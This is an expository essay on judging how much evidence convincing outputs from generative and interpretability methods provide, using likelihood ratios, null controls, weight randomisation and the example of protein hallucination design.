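To weigh an output as evidence for a claim, one has to know how often the same procedure would produce it if the claim were false. A working link to a stranger's Facebook page is strong evidence that the model memorised the link, but a fluent definition of a nonsense string is no evidence that the string means anything. This probability is central to *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, July 2026).

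### The likelihood ratio of a convincing output

Let *T* be the claim that an output reflects what it is supposed to reflect, such as the picture a volunteer saw. Let *C* be the event that the output looks convincing. The likelihood ratio is

Λ = Pr(*C* | *T*) / Pr(*C* | ¬*T*),

where ¬*T* means that the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim before anyone saw the output by Λ gives the odds afterwards, so a ratio of 1 changes nothing.

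If a method works, its outputs will usually look convincing, so the numerator is often close to 1 and Λ depends mainly on the denominator. People tend to underestimate the denominator because they think of everything the program could have produced. If there are *N* possible outputs and all of them seem equally likely, the chance of a lucky match seems to be 1/*N*. But a trained generator returns only a small part of that range. If it produces a convincing output with probability *γ* when the claim is false, the effective number of options is

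*k*_eff = 1/*γ*.

The reader then overestimates the weight of the evidence by log(*N*/*k*_eff), which Kamitani and Shirakawa call phantom evidence. Every extra pixel multiplies the number of possible pictures, so a higher resolution increases *N* enormously, but it leaves *k*_eff unchanged if the generator still draws the same few subjects. Since the numerator cannot exceed 1, Λ cannot exceed *k*_eff.

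Watkins's definitions show how low this limit can be. About 63% of the random points he sampled among GPT-J's tokens received a definition about membership of a group. If someone proposed that one of these points stands for group membership because its definition mentions group membership, *k*_eff would be about 1/0.63, or 1.6. The definition could therefore raise the odds on the proposal by a factor of at most 1.6.

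### How 19.8 bits become 1.4

The denominator also grows when researchers select their best result or when the correct answers leak into the analysis. Suppose they try *m*_eff independent analyses and report the most convincing one. Let *λ* be the degree of leakage, from 0 to 1, and *r* the probability that a leaked analysis looks convincing even though the claim is false. Then

Pr(*C* | ¬*T*) ≈ 1 − (1 − *γ_λ*)^*m*_eff, where *γ_λ* = (1 − *λ*)*γ* + *λr*.

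The total overestimate is log(*N* × Pr(*C* | ¬*T*)). If false successes are still rare, this is roughly

log(*N*/*k*_eff) + log *m*_eff + log(*γ_λ*/*γ*),

with one term for the generator's narrow range, one for selection and one for leakage.

In Kamitani and Shirakawa's example, a reader imagines a million possible outputs, the generator has 50 effective options, the researchers run 20 analyses without leakage, and a genuine result looks convincing 90% of the time. These values are illustrative. The last column of the table also assumes that the claim had a 10% chance of being true beforehand.

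| What the reader allows for | Chance of a convincing output if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Bits of evidence | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million equally likely outputs | 0.0001% | 900,000 | 19.8 | 99.999% |
| Only 50 effective options | 2% | 45 | 5.5 | 83% |
| 50 effective options and the best of 20 analyses | 33% | 2.7 | 1.4 | 23% |

The reader who felt certain should still think the claim is probably false. With 35 analyses instead of 20, the researchers would find a convincing result more than half the time even if there were nothing to find.

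Leakage can remove the remaining evidence. If *λ* were 0.1 and every leaked analysis looked convincing, *γ_λ* would be 0.118, and the best of 20 analyses would look convincing 92% of the time when the claim is false. That is slightly more often than the 90% assumed for a genuine result, so the output would provide no evidence for the claim.

### Realism compared with identification

The same picture can provide very different amounts of evidence, depending on how people judge it. Kamitani and Shirakawa suppose that a picture reconstructed from a volunteer's brain scan looks realistic 95% of the time if it is genuine and 90% of the time if it is spurious. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so realism is very weak evidence that the picture is genuine. If the test is instead to pick the picture the volunteer saw from 100 candidates, a genuine reconstruction might lead to the right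 choice 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time, which gives a ratio of 90.

These values are also illustrative, and the 1% holds only if the candidates are hard to tell apart. If a spurious reconstruction gets the general subject right and only ten of the 100 candidates share that subject, the program would succeed by luck one time in ten, and the ratio would fall to 9.

Kamitani and Shirakawa disclose that their main case comes from their own critical work on brain-image reconstruction, and that they selected it from several candidates. Their account of how common the problem is depends partly on that work, though their formulas do not.

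### Objections and limits

The largest drop in the table, from 19.8 bits to 5.5, depends on a reader who treats a million outputs as equally likely. A competent evaluator would never do this and would measure chance by shuffling the data and repeating the analysis. Kamitani and Shirakawa accept this objection, but reply that *N* describes what an audience assumes rather than the study itself, and that the overestimate can be stated only for a chosen *N*. The first drop therefore measures a reader's mistake, while the further drop from 5.5 bits to 1.4 results from the researchers' own conduct.

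The number of analyses is also uncertain. Researchers rarely list every analysis they might have tried, and similar analyses aren't independent, so *m*_eff has no unique value. There are also several ways to count effective options, and Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that theirs gives the lowest count, which favours their argument. The formula is more useful for finding where evidence was lost than for calculating exactly how much was lost.

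Demanding tests can also reject genuine results. If only 20% of genuine reconstructions passed the test with 100 candidates, the ratio of the genuine pass rate to the spurious pass rate would be 20 instead of 90, and if only 2% passed, it would be 2. Researchers should therefore choose the test with the highest ratio, which isn't always the test that the fewest spurious outputs pass.

The reasoning here is Bayesian, and Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that the mathematics isn't new. If better models produce more convincing outputs, those outputs are better evidence only if training also makes false ones less convincing. Software that detects AI-generated material doesn't help much, because it indicates who or what made an output, not whether the output is true.

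### Running the whole procedure without the evidence

A null control directly measures how often the result looks convincing without the evidence. Researchers remove the evidence or replace it with noise, then rerun everything else.

In the best-known example, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling (*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*). A standard analysis tested 8,064 voxels for a change in signal while the photographs were on display. At a significance threshold of 0.001, 16 voxels passed, some of them in a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity. Chance alone should produce about eight false positives in 8,064 tests, and neighbouring voxels tend to pass together. When the researchers corrected for the number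 of tests, no voxel passed, even at a much more lenient threshold.

The correction was already available in every major software package, but many researchers didn't use it. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that it was used in 193 of 260 relevant papers that *NeuroImage* published in 2008, and in nine of 42 presentations at one conference session. They also point out that if researchers select voxels because they correlate strongly with a task, then report the correlation in those same voxels, the figure will be too high even after correction.

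One salmon proves that a procedure can find something where there is nothing, but not how often this happens. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to methods that explain neural networks and recommends repeating the null control *B* times. The *p*-value is then

*p* = (1 + *b*)/(*B* + 1),

where *b* is the number of null runs that score at least as high as the real one. The lowest possible value is 1/(*B* + 1), so even 20 runs can give a result below 0.05.

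A low *p*-value doesn't provide a likelihood ratio, because it leaves out how often real evidence would pass the same test. To estimate that rate, researchers also need cases in which they know the evidence is present. If 3 of 100 null runs and 60 of 100 such cases look convincing, the likelihood ratio is about 20.

A null control must include every choice the researchers made. In Kamitani and Shirakawa's example, a control that generates one output from noise would look convincing 2% of the time, but one that repeats all 20 analyses and keeps the best would look convincing 33% of the time. Anyone who ran only the first kind would underestimate the probability of getting a convincing output from noise by a factor of 17.

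Some replacement inputs are stricter controls than others. For brain data, a recording from another trial is stricter than Gaussian noise. The equivalent control for a nonsense string is to ask the model to define the empty string and many other random strings. If those definitions are just as specific as the one that caught someone's attention, that definition carries little information about its string.

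Null controls can miss overlap between the test set and the training data. There was probably such overlap for the speech recogniser adapted to brain recordings. Replacing the recording removes both the brain signal and the cue to a memorised sentence, so the control can't separate their effects.

### Randomising the weights

If a finding is about what a model learned, it should disappear when random numbers replace the learned weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this test on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. They explain the reasoning with the function

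*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂.

A linear model with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ has the gradient (*w*₁, *w*₂), which describes how strongly each input affects the output. Changing the weights changes the gradient, so any explanation based on the gradient should change too. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested this on real networks by resetting their weights, either cumulatively through the layers or one layer at a time, and comparing the saliency maps before and after.

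*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts that some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, produced maps that didn't depend on the network's weights. In a second test, these methods were also insensitive to whether the network had been trained on shuffled labels. Their maps looked like sensible explanations because they highlighted visible features of the image, which are there whatever the network has learned.

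Failing the test doesn't always mean a method is uninformative. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for trained and random networks differed clearly. When an image contains a single prominent object, a good explanation and a meaningless one may highlight the same pixels.

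Random weights are also a stricter baseline than random guessing for probes, the simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes on every layer of BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative far more accurately than guessing would. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The likely reason is that repeated words share a vector, as with the autoencoders that scored well on random networks. In a test for parts of speech, BERT's middle layers did beat the random copies.

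Randomising only some of a model's weights can show where information comes from. In one study, researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in a small Pythia model. The token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. When the researchers kept the embeddings but randomised every later layer, the last layer still explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than this, so they had added geographic information to what the embeddings already contained. If the researchers had compared the final layers only with guessing, they would have attributed all of the information to the later layers.

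An explanation can pass the randomisation test without being the only one that does. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two internal units, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. One researcher switches off *B*, sees that the output is still correct and concludes that *A* alone produces it. Another switches off *A* and concludes the same about *B*. Both conclusions would pass the test, because a random network would support neither. The researchers could reveal the mistake by setting *A* to 1 when the input is 0. The output changes to 1, which an explanation based on *B* alone doesn't predict.

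Comparing a language model's output with that of a copy with random weights is of little use for fluent text. The random copy produces only a jumble of tokens, so any sentence from the trained model would look significant by comparison. Partly trained versions of the model, or other models trained on similar text, are better baselines.

### Changing the prompt and the seed

Repeating a prompt with different random seeds shows which details come from sampling. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for the same person. Greedy decoding hides this variation.

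Changing the prompt shows which details of an output come from the wording, as when Watkins replaced "a typical definition of" with "means". The best changes are ones that shouldn't matter if the output reflects a real meaning. For example, DALL-E 2's supposed word for insects stopped producing insects when the picture style was changed.

Neither change detects a stable habit. A model that describes every unknown word as a member of a group will do so consistently, and the consistency may look like confirmation. Kamitani and Shirakawa give a formula for how little such repetition can add. If *n* results have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, they are worth

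*n*_eff = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 results are worth about nine and 1,000 are worth about ten. A large gallery of pictures from one generator may therefore be little better as evidence than a small one.

### Reporting every sample and fixing the reading in advance

Readers can only correct for selection if they know what the researchers discarded. Suppose each analysis gives a score drawn from the standard Gaussian distribution when there is nothing to find. The best of 100 scores is typically about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.1. Someone who sees only the best score might take it for a strong result. With generative models, researchers can make 1,000 attempts with little effort, so they can now easily select results this way without noticing.

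A full record should include abandoned prompts, seeds and scoring methods as well as the outputs from the final set-up. Such records are rare. A review of mental-image reconstruction by Zhang and colleagues proposed a ten-item checklist and applied it to ten studies. None reported every item in a form that readers could fully check. The reviewers stress that this finding describes the studies' reporting, not the quality of the research, and the checklist is not an established standard.

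Incentives are part of the problem, because a researcher who admits to 200 attempts may have more trouble in peer review than a competitor who made just as many but reports only one. Kamitani and Shirakawa suggest that journals ask for a record of the analyses and treat any reported number of attempts as a minimum.

Even a complete record can be interpreted too generously, because people can find a pattern in almost any collection of outputs. Researchers can prevent this by deciding what will count as a success before they see the outputs. They might write down the categories, have someone else sort the outputs without knowing which came from the null control, and compare the totals for each group.

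Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that it matters whether a claim was chosen before or after the observation, because selection changes the observation. They are answering the argument that timing shouldn't matter because the likelihood ratio is the same either way. When the claim is false, "at least one of 20 analyses looked convincing" is much more probable than "this analysis looked convincing". The second description is accurate if the reading was fixed in advance.

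Registering a poor criterion in advance doesn't improve it. Researchers could register a plan to judge pictures by realism, follow it exactly and still end up with a likelihood ratio of 1.06.

### Measures that the generator didn't optimise

A generator can score well on a measure because its designers optimised it for that measure. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe an example from their group's reanalysis of a study that reconstructed imagined pictures from brain scans. The method adjusted each picture to match CLIP features decoded from the scan. When the group used those features alone, the pictures differed substantially from the targets but still scored about 75% in pairwise comparisons based on CLIP features, where guessing would score 50%. They scored barely above chance on pixel correlation, which the method hadn't optimised.

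The 75% mainly confirms that the program can produce pictures with the features it was given. The pixel result isn't decisive either, since a good picture shifted slightly to the left would also have a low pixel correlation. Several measures with different weaknesses are safer than one. The reanalysis was still under review when Kamitani and Shirakawa cited it.

A second language model is a questionable judge because, if it learned from text similar to the generator's, it may find the same invented answers plausible. Kamitani and Shirakawa also cite evidence that models recognise and prefer their own writing. The judge is more useful if it receives the correct answer or other information that the generator couldn't influence.

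Some tests are much harder to pass by accident. A program that checks formal proofs will reject a persuasive but invalid argument, though it can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Events after a model's training ended can test its predictions, and a physical experiment can test a claim about nature. Any of these tests loses some of its value if developers train the generator to pass it. A GAN is the extreme case, because its generator trains against a network that is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. If the generator becomes perfect, that network can do no better than chance.

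### Proteins that began as random sequences

An output with a likelihood ratio near 1 can still be a useful idea to test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its requirements for this reason. Kamitani and Shirakawa ask only that researchers not present a hypothesis as a confirmed result.

The most successful example comes from biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and a neural network called trRosetta predicts the distances between the chain's parts when folded. Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021), in *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, gave it random sequences of 100 amino acids. The predicted distances were vague, which was appropriate because a random sequence almost never folds into a definite shape. This output showed the network's uncertainty, which a sentence printed by greedy decoding does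 not.

The researchers then changed the sequences to make the predictions sharper. At each step, a program replaced one amino acid at random and ran the network again. It used the KL divergence to measure how much the predicted distances differed from a background distribution of typical distances for a chain of that length, and generally kept changes that increased this divergence. After about 20,000 steps, the predictions were usually as sharp as those for natural proteins.

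They repeated this from different starting points to get 2,000 designs, whose sequences were no more similar to known proteins than expected by chance. The search had selected the sequences for sharp predictions, so those predictions were not evidence that the designs would fold. The designs might have exploited quirks of the network, much as an optimised string of gibberish can make a chatbot print a chosen sentence.

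The researchers therefore tested 129 of the designs using measures that had played no part in the search. They first simulated the proteins with Rosetta, a physics-based folding program. For 82 of them, the most stable shape it found was close to the design. They then produced all 129 proteins in bacteria. Twenty-seven (21%) formed well-behaved molecules in solution and absorbed polarised light in a way consistent with the intended structures.

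That measurement shows what kinds of coil and sheet a protein contains, but not its exact shape. The researchers determined the full structures of three proteins, and all three resembled the designs, with average deviations of about 1.8, 2.5 and 3.7 ångströms. The third was a version whose surface they had altered. They didn't report running the same laboratory tests on unoptimised random sequences, which would have shown how often such sequences pass. But even if 1% of random sequences passed, only about one of the 129 would have passed by luck.

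The random sequences contained no information about folding. They mainly determined which of many possible designs the search reached, much as the starting noise determines which image a diffusion model produces. The information about folding came from the natural proteins on which trRosetta was trained, and the laboratory results showed that the network had learned something true about them.

Later work produced closer matches. Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, designed groups of identical proteins that fit together, and seven crystal structures deviated from the designs by a median of 0.6 ångströms. In *Hallucination of closed repeat proteins containing central pockets*, about 74% of roughly 28,000 designs passed three computational checks. This figure isn't comparable with the 21% from 2021, because passing a prediction program's checks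 is easier than folding in a test tube.
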